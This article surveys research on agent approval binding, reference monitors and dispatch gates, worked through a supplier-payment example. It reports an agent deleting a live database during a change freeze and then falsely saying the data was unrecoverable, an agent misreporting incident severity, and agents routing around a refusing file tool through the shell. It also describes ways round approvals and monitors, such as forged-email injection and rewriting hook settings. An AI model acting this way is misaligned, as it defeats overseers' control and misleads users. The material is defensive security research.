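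When an action is reversible, people can review the result instead of each step. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, and prompts the user beforehand only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes were still awaiting the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions.

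Someone has to decide whether to approve a bank transfer before it is sent, because the company may be unable to recover the money afterward. Reading the approval prompt closely may not be enough unless the reviewer also confirms the account number with the supplier.

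## What an approval covers and what then executes

Suppose the reviewer phones the supplier, confirms the account ending 4471 and approves a payment of €1,200. The runtime may send the payment seconds or hours later. Before it does, the agent could change the amount, or someone could edit a record the payment refers to. Afterwards, the runtime could retry a payment that has already gone through. If the approval is only a "yes" attached to the session, it covers all three cases.

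*Approval binding* ties an approval to one exact action, so changing the action voids the approval. This protects the reviewer only if the approval prompt described the action accurately and the approval covers everything that determines the outcome.

### The rule for online payments

European banks have worked under a rule of this kind for years. The EBA, the European Union's banking authority, explains that payment providers must link the authentication of a remote electronic payment to a specific amount and a specific payee. The detailed rule on this *dynamic linking*, in a chapter titled *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, has four parts:

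- The provider makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The provider accepts the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one invalidates the code.

The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen throughout the process. Otherwise, a criminal could show the payer one amount and obtain a valid code for another.

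The rule is less strict for a batch of payments, where the code must be specific to the total and the payees but not to each payee's share. When an agent pays several suppliers at once, the approval should therefore also cover the individual amounts.

The EU is replacing its payments law. Berryman (2026) notes in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council adopted its position on 29 October, but in early November Parliament had yet to hold its second reading and the new rules were not yet law.

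### Seven properties

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the same idea to agents. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval, and only if the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. They divide this test into seven properties:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Independence from the agent | The agent cannot read, forge, answer or reuse the approval |
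| Binding to the exact effect | The action that runs is the one the approver's device signed |
| Single use | The approval expires, and it allows at most one execution |
| Trusted display | Trusted software builds the display from the action, and different actions never look the same |
| Verifiable record | An outsider who has only the approver's public key can check what the device signed |
| Limited scope | A standing permission matches every approved argument, except for fields it explicitly leaves open within a limit |
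| Limits on repeated requests | The agent cannot obtain approval by asking again and again |

Common approval methods lack one or more of these. If the user types "yes" in the agent's own chat, the agent controls both the question and the channel for the answer. A one-time code from a phone comes from a separate device, but the code isn't tied to a specific payment, so it could authorize a different one. A prompt on the phone is better unless the agent writes the text, because the user then approves the agent's description of the payment, which may not match the payment itself.

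### One payment, step by step

To test these properties, Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up), which runs on a separate computer from the agent. They present it as a combination of existing ideas, not a new invention. The supplier's payment would pass through it as follows:

1. **Normalise the call.** The agent sends a tool call $q$, which includes the tool's name, its arguments and the context, such as the user and session. The gateway converts it into a standard description, $\Delta = \operatorname{Canon}(q)$. This lists the kind of effect, every argument and its type, all recipients, and an expiry time. The gateway refuses a call with an argument that the tool's definition does not include.
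2. **Hash it.** The gateway computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the description: $$h = H(\operatorname{JCS}(\Delta)).$$ JCS is a standard way of writing structured data so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and $H$ is the hash function SHA-256. In practice, any change to the description gives a different digest.
3. **Build the display.** If the policy calls for approval, the gateway stores $\Delta$ and gives the agent only a reference number. It sends the approver's phone a card built from $\Delta$, showing €1,200, the account number and the other arguments. The agent's explanation is not part of $\Delta$. It appears in a collapsed box, labelled as untrusted.
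4. **Sign.** The approver confirms with a *passkey*, a private key held on the phone. The phone signs a challenge $$c = H(\operatorname{JCS}(\{\text{tag}, h, id, n, g\})),$$ where the tag identifies the format, $id$ is the reference number, $n$ is a random value for this approval alone, and $g$ is the digest of a standing permission, if the approver grants one.
5. **Execute the stored call.** The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the $\Delta$ that it stored earlier. If the agent sends its arguments again and they give a different digest, the gateway refuses and nothing runs.

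Normalising comes first because the same action can take several forms. For example, publishing data outside a company may appear as a shell command in one runtime and as a tool call in another (Wang, 2026, *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*).

After the approver has signed, events would affect the payment in these ways:

| Event after approval | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent changes the account from 4471 to 4472 | Refused, because the digest differs |
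| The agent changes the amount from €1,200 to €1,201 | Refused, because the digest differs |
| The agent changes the payment reference | Refused, because the digest covers every argument |
| The agent lists the same arguments in another order | Goes ahead, because the normalised call is the same |
| The agent presents the approval again after the payment | Refused, because the approval has been used |
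| The agent presents the approval in another session | Refused, because it belongs to the original session |
| The supplier closes the account | Goes ahead, because nothing in the call has changed |

An approval that covers the payment reference goes further than the European rule, which concerns only the amount and payee. Kodathala and colleagues tested a narrower display on a simulated approver that sometimes overlooks details. When the approver saw only the payee and amount, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when it saw the full card. Some attacks changed fields that the shorter display left out.

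A single-use approval can leave a payment's outcome uncertain if a connection fails. The gateway marks the approval as used before it sends the payment, so if the bank never replies, it may be unclear whether the money has gone. *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026), a proposal that has not been adopted as a standard, includes uncertain outcomes among the cases the executing software has to handle. The gateway should check with the bank whether the first payment went through before anyone approves a second.

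### Standing permissions and running totals

An approver who expects more payments to the supplier can tick "allow similar". The gateway then builds a standing permission from the payment on the card. If that payment used tool $t$, recipient $r$ and amount $a_0$, a later payment $(t', r', a')$ qualifies only when

$$t' = t, \qquad r' = r, \qquad a' \le a_0.$$

The other arguments must also match, except for free text of limited length. The permission applies to one session and has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total. This is much narrower than the "always allow" button in many agents, but a careless approval still has lasting effects. In simulated attempts to extend a permission to a new recipient, offering this option cut the attempts' success rate from 20% to zero when the approver read the main fields, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved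 without reading.

ASU also keeps a running total of actions and spending, which rules on individual calls do not. By default, a user's agent needs a fresh approval after five actions or $200 in ten minutes, even if it has a standing permission. In tests without such a limit, splitting a large payment into small ones succeeded every time, whatever the approval method, because the policy did not require approval for the small payments.

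### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. Tamarin proved, for any number of sessions, that an action runs only if the approver accepted that exact action or a standing permission that covers it, and that each approval of a single action allows at most one execution. The proof of acceptance assumes that the approver decides from the trusted part of the card, that only the phone's owner can register the first passkey, and that the page displaying the card is honest.

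All three are necessary, because removing any one of them produced a failure in the Tamarin analysis. The page has to show the payment accurately because a passkey signs the challenge without displaying it. An approver who relies on the agent's explanation can sign the real payment while believing it is a different one, so the record of what the phone signed doesn't prove what the approver understood.

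### Microsoft's design

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit includes a similar approval design. Its specification, ADR 0030, requires that each approval be tied to a digest of the whole action and work only once, and that the action be refused when a check fails. A language model's answer cannot count as a human approval.

Kodathala and colleagues found this toolkit's design the strongest of those by others that they tested. When they changed an action's arguments after approval, the digest changed and the action did not run. They identified two limitations, both acknowledged in the project's documentation. The toolkit writes some decimal numbers differently from the JCS standard, so a checker in another programming language could compute a different digest for the same action. This mismatch would block a legitimate action but would not let an unapproved one run. The toolkit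 also leaves it to the surrounding software to limit approval requests, and the researchers were able to open 50 at once.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol also bound its payments well, and every attempt to change what an approval covered failed. But its sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chooses, while the binding uses the merchant's identifier. Two payees can therefore look the same to the approver, even though the signature distinguishes them.

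### The audit of ten runtimes

Most developers start from a general-purpose agent framework, so Kodathala and colleagues also audited the approval features of ten runtimes. They ran nine of them with a scripted stand-in for the model and reviewed the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Some runtimes have more than one approval feature and one has none. In eight cases, the researchers could measure whether the approved call was the one that ran:

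| Result | Runtime | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Passed (3) | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code approval, MCP's Python toolkit | The approved arguments were the ones that ran |
| Partial (1) | Google ADK | Resisted changes through its own interface, but not through its stored session data |
| Failed (4) | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's tool hook | Something other than the approver could change the arguments after approval |

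The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. The CrewAI failure was minor. The researchers did not count an approver's edits to the arguments as a failure, since many approval systems legitimately allow them.

The other properties were weaker. In five cases, an approval appeared to work only once but worked again if someone restored the run to an earlier state, because the approval had no expiry or unique number of its own. Kodathala and colleagues could test repeated requests in seven cases and found no limit in any of them. In five runtimes, a single model turn could produce 20 pending approvals. They also concluded from reading the interfaces that no runtime produces a record an outsider could verify.

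Passing the binding test did not guarantee a reliable display either. In a separate test of MCP's form prompts, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests. Under MCP's specification, developers are already supposed to use a different mode for sensitive requests.

These results describe the features as the frameworks provide them, but a careful developer can store approvals with unique numbers, restrict who may resume a paused run and build a better display. The audit does not cover the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor.

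An approval also has to be tied to the reviewed step in every interface where a user can approve an action. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from an open-source web publishing project, describes an agent feature that did this in one interface but not in another. The software could also execute an action after failing to save who had approved it.

### Showing the call itself

Binding does not help an approver who misunderstands the action. To measure the effect of the display, Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models from nine vendors as automated approvers. The models judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones designed to look slightly suspicious. For each one, the model received the user's original request and either the agent's description of the action or the trusted card.

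The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they had only the description and 98% when they had the card. Every model improved, with the weakest going from 13% to 90%, and no model refused more than 52% from descriptions alone. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a second recipient that its description left out. All 15 models approved this request when given the description and refused it when given the card.

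The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, whereas they accepted all of them when they read the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which had replaced the text of messages with placeholders that appeared on the card. Of the 103 refusals, 88 objected to sending a placeholder, and without those the rate would be about 2%. The flaw cannot explain the improvement in detection, because the models would still have detected 92% of harmful requests if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

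The card was least effective, at 88%, when the altered value was visible but plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped. In the supplier case, the approver may have nothing to compare the number with, because a request to "pay the latest invoice" contains no account number. The card would accurately display the forged number. ASU can flag a recipient as new, which gives the approver a reason to check, but the card does not show where the number came from.

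The study had no human participants, so it offers no comparable evidence about people. Its simulated approvers show only how much the outcome depends on what a person reads. In 609 AgentDojo cases where the agent misdescribed its action, 54% of attacks succeeded when the approver saw the agent's own description, and 3% succeeded when the approver saw the card and compared it with the task. If the approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation, which cut the rate to 5%. The explanation did not measurably harm the 15 language models' decisions, so leaving it out is mainly a precaution for human approvers.

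### Whether a second device helps

ASU sends its card to a phone, but Kodathala and colleagues also tested a version that displays the same card on the agent's own computer, without a signature. The results were identical in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver, and in every AgentDojo test. The other three differed because only the phone version offered standing permissions, so the second device itself had no measurable benefit in these tests.

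This result was predictable because no experiment involved an attacker who controlled the computer's display. A phone should help against such an attacker, and its signature provides a record that a bank or auditor can verify later. For a company whose agent runs on a well-protected computer, the trusted display is the more urgent improvement.

Neither device solves the problem of repeated requests, since each new request gives the approver another chance to make a mistake. When the agent could ask without limit, a simulated approver that sometimes missed details always let an attack through eventually. ASU allows one pending card per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, which reduced the attack success rate to between 45% and 60%. The exact rate depends on how often the approver is assumed to miss details.

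### When the approved command is unchanged

A digest of the arguments is enough only if the arguments determine what happens. Many commands also read files when they run. For example, a developer might approve a workflow file that deploys a company's software, while other files set the software's permissions. If one of those other files changes after the approval, the workflow's digest still matches, but the deployment has a different effect.

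Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, defines the *authority set* $A(R,t)$ as all the files in the project $R$ that the task $t$ is configured to read. If $S$ is the set of files that an approval covers, the approval is *sound* when

$$S \supseteq A(R,t)$$

and *exact* when $S = A(R,t)$. A sound approval becomes invalid if any relevant file changes. An exact one also stays valid when an unrelated file changes. The gate can calculate one digest for the whole set,

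$$d = H\big(p_1, H(R[p_1]), \ldots, p_k, H(R[p_k])\big),$$

where $p_1, \ldots, p_k$ are the names of the files in order and $R[p_i]$ is the content of file $p_i$. If a tool reads everything in a folder, the approval has to cover the list of files in that folder as well, or a new file could change the outcome without changing any existing one.

Hossen examined 5,251 commits in the histories of 20 public software projects. Of these, 542 changed a file that the approved task would read, and 296 of those 542 (54.6%) did not change the approved file itself. These were ordinary changes by developers, not attacks. In a separate demonstration on a copy of one project, Hossen edited one line of a settings file, which reduced the number of approvers required for a high-risk change from one to zero. The approved file did not change, so a check of that file alone still passed.

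The 54.6% figure is rough because three projects accounted for 203 of the 296 commits. Resampling the projects gives a plausible range of 36% to 71%. Hossen also chose projects in which the approved file depends on other files, so the figure does not apply to software projects in general. In projects of this kind, however, checking only the approved file can miss a large share of the relevant changes.

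The simplest solution, which Hossen recommends wherever possible, is to approve a complete snapshot of the project and run exactly that snapshot. This does not suit a standing permission to run a deployment command over several weeks, because any change to the project, even an unrelated one, would end the approval. Many standing permissions have the opposite fault of matching only the text of a command, so they remain valid however the files it uses change. In the projects Hossen studied, a permission tied to the authority set would have needed renewal on about one commit in ten.

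### Who decides which files count

An agent that has just read a project can still omit relevant files when it lists them. Hossen tested this with Codex CLI, using GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 62 runs across four tasks, the agents computed 61 digests correctly, and 59 of their records covered every relevant file in the copy they were given. But in 16 runs of one deployment task, they chose five different sets of files, and two of those records left out all 42 files that described what to deploy.

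Each faulty record had a valid digest of the files it covered, so it looked as sound as the others. The agents also usually failed to recognise when approval of one file was enough. When they could report that a single-file approval was insufficient, they did so in 44 of the 48 runs where it was insufficient and in 15 of the 16 where it was sufficient.

The gate should therefore compute the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can verify. Some deployment tools can save a plan that contains the configuration they used, then execute that plan. A project can also keep its own reviewed list. Covering whole folders is easier, but it causes unnecessary approval renewals and can miss files elsewhere. In two of the three tasks that depended on several files, one relevant file was outside the main folders.

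The task must run from the same content that the gate checked. If the command reads the files again after the check, they could have changed in between. Hossen's method applies only to files in the project, so downloaded packages, passwords and the current state of a cloud service need their own controls.

A payment can depend on surrounding data in the same way. If the approved call is "pay supplier 17" and the payment system looks up the account when it sends the money, an edit to the supplier register redirects the payment without changing the call. The gateway should look up the account before it builds the card, so that the card the approver reads and signs includes the account number. The payment system must then use that number without looking it up again.

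A digest cannot detect that the supplier closed the account an hour after the approval. A short expiry time reduces the risk, and the runtime can check the account's status again just before payment. Kodathala and colleagues mention AID-Guard, which rechecks both the approved request and the service provider's state just before the action takes effect. If the new check contradicts what the approver relied on, the runtime should stop the payment and ask for approval again, even if every argument still matches.

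## Building the checks into an agent runtime

A recheck just before payment helps only if the payment cannot go out without it. James Anderson described the kind of component this takes in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. His *reference monitor* checks every attempt by a program to use a resource, and it has to meet three requirements:

- Every access passes through the monitor.
- The program it controls cannot alter it.
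- It is small and simple enough for people to verify that it works.

In an agent, the controlled program is the model and everything it can run. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats CaMeL, FIDES and Progent as reference monitors around the agent's tools, and classifies faults using the requirements for a reference monitor. If a secret leaks through a side channel, some access bypasses the monitor. If a language model writes the policy, as one does for Progent, the policy is harder to verify.

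In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems, which have had such monitors for decades. They looked for agent counterparts to 116 operating-system mechanisms and found none for 65, most of them protections. They also graded common defences against Anderson's three requirements. Rules in the system prompt failed all three. Hooks, information-flow control and sandboxes, which sit outside the model, met the first two, but some were not fully verifiable.

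A monitor that meets the requirements can support a guarantee about which calls run. *Trident* (2026) gives a formal proof that every call run under its design satisfies a fixed root policy, whatever text the agent has read. The proof assumes that all calls pass through the monitor, that tool descriptions are accurate and that the approval channel is trustworthy. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such policies, notes that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. A monitor can also follow a rule correctly and still allow harm, for example when the rule relies on a company directory that an attacker has changed.

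### Why a warning is not a check

Labeling untrusted content and telling the model to be careful with it would be much easier, but Maloyan and Namiot (2026) argue in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* that this cannot be relied on, because the model still makes the decision and the warning is only more text in its input.

In their example, an email recommends a "daily health check" for the user's computer and includes a web address controlled by an attacker. The agent saves a note about the email. Days later, the user asks the agent to set up the health check from the email. The researchers gave a model the user's request and the note, along with the security warning that the agent OpenClaw adds to outside content. In 19 of 20 trials, the model wrote a valid request for a scheduled job that would report to the attacker's address. The test covered one scenario and one unnamed model, so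 the rate is weak evidence about others, but it does show that a model can write such a request despite the warning.

Recognising a forgery does not always stop a model from acting on it either. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) examined 509 cases in which models carried out an instruction. In 25 of them, the model had stated in the same response that the claim behind the instruction was forged. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stopped after detecting a forgery, so the protection depends on which model a company uses.

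Maloyan and Namiot's alternative is a gate outside the model. Let $\Pi(a)$ be the set of all sources that contributed to action $a$, and $T$ the set of sources the owner trusts. The gate applies the rule

$$\text{allow}(a) \iff \text{kind}(a) \in C \ \wedge\ \text{known}(a) \ \wedge\ \big(\Pi(a) \subseteq T \ \vee\ \text{attest}(a)\big).$$

Here $C$ is a fixed list of the action types the gate can handle, and $\text{known}(a)$ means the runtime can account for every input. $\text{attest}(a)$ means the owner has approved this exact action on a separate device that the model cannot write to. In the example, $\Pi(a)$ includes the email's sender, so the gate blocks the job until the owner is shown the web address and approves the job.

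Under this rule, everything that has appeared in the model's context during the session counts as a contributor, so once one outside email enters the context, every consequential action needs an approval. The researchers proved that the gate enforces this rule under seven assumptions about the runtime, and they built five of its ten planned hooks. They have not yet measured how many attacks the gate stops or how much legitimate work it delays.

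*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) measured the difference between what models request and what a tool accepts. Each model faced 240 cases in which the proof of authority was invalid. The models varied in how often they asked to go ahead, but the tool checked the proof itself and rejected every invalid one. A warning can still reduce the number of bad requests, so people have fewer to review.

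### Where a gate can sit

The four main places for a gate have different information and different blind spots.

| Place | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent's process | The full call and the session around it | Actions by another route, and changes to its own settings |
| Middleware around memory and tools | The label and history of each value | Tools and memory writes outside the framework |
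| Separate gateway that holds the credentials | Every call that needs those credentials | Where a value came from, unless the runtime sends its label |
| Receiving service | The current state of the account or file, and whether a request is a repeat | What the user wanted and what the agent had read |

A *hook* is a script or function that the runtime calls at a fixed point. In Claude Code, a hook can inspect a shell command before it runs and deny it. Anthropic specifies that returning no decision does not approve the command, which then goes through the normal permission process. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a hook can also change a call's input. Such a hook has to run before anyone approves the call, or the approval will be for the original input instead of the changed one.

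A hook that crashes or otherwise fails may not block the action it was supposed to check. In Command Code, another coding agent, the tool still runs if the hook's output is unreadable or its script ends with an unexpected error code, according to the *Hooks Reference*.

Claude Code reads its hooks from settings files, which the agent may be able to edit. When Li, Huang and colleagues switched off permission prompts, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI could all write to their own settings files. The researchers did not test whether the agents adopted the changes, but a company should still keep these files where the agent's account cannot write.

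*Middleware* is a layer inside the agent's framework that handles every memory operation or tool call, so it can carry labels from one step to the next. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes how Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as middleware in May 2026. For memory, the AWS guidance *Secure agent memory and state* recommends sending every write through one validation process. It warns that developers often validate only what arrives through the public interface, so tool outputs, messages from other agents and merged notes reach memory unchecked.

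A company can't add middleware to a closed product, and it has to re-establish any guarantee each time the agent's software changes. *Kairos* (2026) therefore places its monitor at the edge of the sandbox, around an unmodified agent. This monitor can control what leaves the sandbox, but it probably can't trace an account number to the memory that supplied it.

A *gateway* is a separate service between the agent and its tools. AWS made a policy feature for its AgentCore Gateway generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). With a policy attached, the gateway checks each request against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language, and blocks any request they don't allow. The rules apply only to requests that pass through the gateway. If the agent can find the bank password in a configuration file, it can pay the supplier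 without the gateway, so the gateway should be the only component with the credentials. Mediated Write-Path uses the same arrangement for memory.

The receiving service makes the change, so it has the last chance to refuse. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), the service compares the request with a permission for one target, one operation and one exact payload. It also checks that neither the permission nor the resource has changed since the permission was granted, which catches an approval that the user withdrew while the agent was working. A company can build these checks into its own systems but not into its bank's. The bank can reject a payment to a closed account, but it has no record of the email that supplied the account number.

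### A proposed specification for tool dispatch

*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) details what a gate should check immediately before a tool runs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is one independent inventor's proposal, not a standard, and it reports no tests. It expires on 28 February 2027 and mentions related patent applications.

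Under the draft, a tool call from the model is only a candidate, and it goes through these steps:

1. **Describe the call.** The runtime records the agent, tool, destination and type of consequence, a digest of the arguments, and the source of the instruction.
2. **Validate it.** A protected component checks that the policy is current, the agent may use the tool and the destination is known. If the consequence is serious and the instruction's source is untrusted, it refuses or refers the call to someone else.
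3. **Issue authority.** The component signs a permission for this one call. In the draft's example, the permission lasts nine seconds.
4. **Check again and run.** The software that runs the tool computes the digest again from the live arguments. If everything matches, it marks the permission as used and runs the tool.

Memory writes and requests to other agents go through the same process. The draft also has a useful test of whether a gate is in the right place. A component is not the gate if the agent can skip it and still produce the effect.

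The draft would need additions to handle the supplier's payment. Its record has one source for the whole instruction, not one for each argument. If the user asks for the payment, a runtime could correctly record the source as "user" even though the account number came from a forged email. The record also has no status field, so it can't show that an account has closed.

### Metis, a working runtime

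*Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes an agent runtime with a single permission gate for built-in tools, shell commands and plugins. The gate first checks whether the agent is in planning mode, where previously saved permissions cannot authorise changes. It then applies protections that hold even when the user has bypassed prompts, followed by the user's rules, limits on folder access, and the current mode's default. The gate uses the first decision that any of these checks returns.

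A model often proposes several calls at once. Metis resolves every question about a batch before it runs any of the calls. For example, the agent might propose removing the supplier's old account from the register and adding the new one. If the runtime removed the old account while the user was still considering the new one, and the user then refused, the supplier would have no account on the register.

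When an agent in Metis starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent can only lose tools:

$$T_{\text{child}} = (T_{\text{parent}} \cap T_{\text{role}} \cap T_{\text{call}}) \setminus D_{\text{role}}.$$

A child agent receives a tool only if its parent has that tool and both the child's role and the specific request allow it. The runtime then removes any tools on the role's deny list, $D_{\text{role}}$. In a test with this restriction and the permission gate in place, Metis blocked an unauthorised action and hid all five tools that could have been used to get around the limits. Without both protections, the action went through and all five tools were visible.

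Yu also tested the gate on one authorised and one unauthorised change through each of five routes, including the shell and plugins. All ten decisions were correct, but the changes did not run. Metis checks a call's form and scope, so it can admit a payment to a forged account if the rules allow payments. It has no equivalent of provenance labels or finding status.

### Two gates in pseudocode

The two gates below illustrate one way to combine published mechanisms, including PPMF's weakest-source rule, ASU's digest and Das's second check before dispatch. Nobody has tested this combination.

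```
function WRITE_GATE(note, event):
    sources = runtime_log.sources(event)       # never from the note's own text
    if sources is empty:
        return QUARANTINE(note)
    note.sources = sources
    note.trust = least_trusted(sources)
    if not policy.may_write(note.trust, note.kind):
        return HOLD_FOR_APPROVAL(note)
    note.status = UNVERIFIED
    for old in memory.conflicts(note):
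        note.status = CONTESTED
        old.status = CONTESTED
    return memory.commit(note)

function DISPATCH_GATE(call, approval):
    call = normalise(call)                     # look up accounts and names now
    if not policy.allows(call):
        return DENY
    for value in policy.sensitive_values(call):
        finding = memory.finding_behind(value)
        if finding is missing
           or finding.trust < policy.minimum_trust(call)
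           or finding.recheck_status() != VERIFIED:
            return HOLD_TO_VERIFY(value)
    if not approval.covers(digest(call)):
        return HOLD_FOR_APPROVAL(call)
    op = journal.begin(call, approval)         # uses up the approval, creates a key
    tool.run(call, key = op.key)
    if affected_system.read(op.key) matches call:
        return journal.finish(op, VERIFIED)
    return journal.finish(op, UNCERTAIN)       # no automatic retry
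```

If an error or timeout occurs before the runtime writes the journal entry, the runtime refuses the call. After that, the tool may already have run, so an error leaves the outcome uncertain.

### The supplier's payment, run twice

The company's register lists a verified account ending 9036 for the supplier. On 2 November, an email from the supplier's mailbox gives a new account ending 4471. In one run the supplier sent the email, and in the other a thief who had broken into the mailbox sent it, so the mail system authenticates the sender both times. On 20 November, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier €1,200. The policy requires a verified finding for the account number, with a trust level of at least "user-confirmed".

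| Field or event | Genuine email | Forged email |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the note | Supplier's mailbox, 2 November | Supplier's mailbox, 2 November |
| Trust in 4471 | External | External |
| Status of 4471 and 9036 | Contested | Contested |
| Payment of €1,200 to 4471 | Held to verify the account | Held to verify the account |
| Clerk phones the number on file | Supplier confirms 4471 | Supplier did not send the email |
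| New status of 4471 | Verified | Retracted |
| New trust in 4471 | User-confirmed | External |
| New status of 9036 | Superseded | Verified |
| Next proposed payment | €1,200 to 4471 | €1,200 to 9036 |
| Digest on the approval | 8c1e… | 52fa… |
| Bank's record after payment | €1,200 sent to 4471 | €1,200 sent to 9036 |

The two runs are identical until the clerk phones. The gates cannot detect the forgery, but they hold the payment until someone has asked the supplier.

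The result depends on whether the phone number on file is correct. If an earlier forged email had changed it, the clerk would call the thief, and both gates would work as designed and still allow the payment. Changes to contact details therefore need the same protection as changes to accounts.

Marking both accounts as contested also lets anyone whose email reaches the agent's memory delay the company's payments. A company that receives many such emails could instead leave the old account verified and alert a clerk, but it would then sometimes pay an account the supplier had closed.

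### What breaks in practice

**Missing labels and failed checks.** A gate that lacks information can *fail closed*, by refusing the action, or *fail open*, by allowing it. Maloyan and Namiot's gate treats an item with no recorded source as untrusted, and refuses an action if the runtime can't list everything that contributed to it. Li, Huang and colleagues sent five kinds of faulty reply to the automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both reviewers blocked the action every time, but only after one to three minutes of retries. In Metis, an optional classifier fails open if the user has chosen to bypass prompts.

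A refusal is more useful if it helps someone resolve the problem. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on agent permissions, recommends that a blocked action return the reason, the state the software observed and a revised proposal. For the supplier's payment, the clerk would get both account numbers and the email. The lecture also warns against treating an operator's absence as permission to continue.

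**Retries.** The dispatch gate writes its journal entry before the tool runs, so if the connection fails, the runtime can look up the payment by its key instead of sending it again. This works only if the bank accepts such a key and recognises a repeat. Yu found related faults in Metis. Two calls with the same identifier produced two results that were indistinguishable in the log, and a write that failed partway left its changes in place.

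**Sub-agents.** In Li, Huang and colleagues' tests, sub-agents inherited all of their parent's file-writing permissions in all 45 runs. A sub-agent that only has to read invoices may therefore be able to change the supplier register. The parent can also be wrong about who wrote a sub-agent's report. In Codex CLI, a false sender line inside a report looked the same as the real one, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI marked the report's text so the two were distinct.

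**Other paths to the same effect.** Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the project folder, even with permission prompts off. When Li, Huang and colleagues gave the agent a task that involved such a write, with no attacker present, it used the shell instead in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. Memory has the same gap if the agent keeps its notes in ordinary files, because a gate on the memory tool does not cover the shell. The runtime can close the gap by restricting the whole process instead of one tool, as Codex CLI's default sandbox does.

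**Restoring saved state.** Many agents can resume an earlier session from a saved transcript. All three coding agents loaded a forged transcript entry as if the user had written it, in eight of eight runs each. An attacker would need write access to the user's files to exploit this, but the agent often has that access. Deleting a memory file did not fully remove a note, because the transcript still contained the note's text.

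Restoring an old copy of the agent's files does not reverse a payment already sent, and it could also bring back the supplier's note from before its retraction or an approval the agent had already used. AWS recommends a signature check on every memory read, which detects an altered record but not an old one whose signature is still valid. The runtime should therefore keep retractions and used approvals outside the state it restores, and recheck each finding's status when a session resumes.

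### Confirming the result

An agent's report that it has finished is only a claim. The UT Austin lecture gives an example from July 2025, when a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent then told its user that the data could not be restored, which turned out to be false.

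For this reason, before the dispatch gate stores "the supplier has been paid" as verified, it looks up the payment at the bank by its key and compares the account, amount and status with the approved call. If the bank has no record yet, the outcome stays uncertain, and later steps in the task can't rely on it.

The read-back can miss errors in anything it doesn't check. Ren, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, describe an agent for design projects that can declare its work complete but can't end a run successfully until ordinary code confirms that every requested item exists and has the right type. A poster with the wrong date would pass, because the code doesn't check the content. Similarly, a bank's "accepted" status shows that the bank has taken the instruction, but not that the supplier has the money.

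The read-back should also come from a system the agent can't edit. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tested agents that handled security incidents. Its defences kept each agent within its assigned scope, but an agent could still misreport how serious its own incident was, and this sometimes set back another agent's work. Reporting was an authorised action, so the monitor didn't block it.

The runtime can record the outcome of each action in an *effect receipt*. The UT Austin lecture suggests recording the approved action, who approved it, the state beforehand, the preconditions checked at execution, and the effects observed afterwards. For the supplier's payment, the receipt would link the email, the clerk's call, the approval and the bank's payment number. If the supplier later complains, the company can find which step went wrong.

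An agent's own transcript is a poor place for these receipts, because Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite theirs when permission prompts were off. Li, Huang and colleagues recommend a log outside the agent that the runtime can add to but not edit. *APPA* (2026), another design for controlling how data flows through an agent, logs and dispatches an approved call in a single step, so no approved call can run without an entry. The log can expose private data, so Das recommends storing a digest instead of the full arguments wherever the digest is enough. Someone investigating a wrong payment, however, will need the actual account number.

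## What enforced checks prevent and what they cost

A gate that holds payments to forged accounts also holds payments to genuine new ones, but most tests of memory defences focus on attacks. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured both effects on the same tasks. It also compared labels that the model can only read with labels that the runtime enforces, which separates the runtime's protection from the model's own caution.

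### Sixty sessions in a simulated office

In late November 2026, Motwani had six current models from four companies work as a back-office assistant for 60 simulated sessions. The assistant handled details about twenty invented companies, such as their payout accounts and billing contacts. The user stated 20 details directly, and another 15 genuine details appeared only in outside documents, such as a supplier's email.

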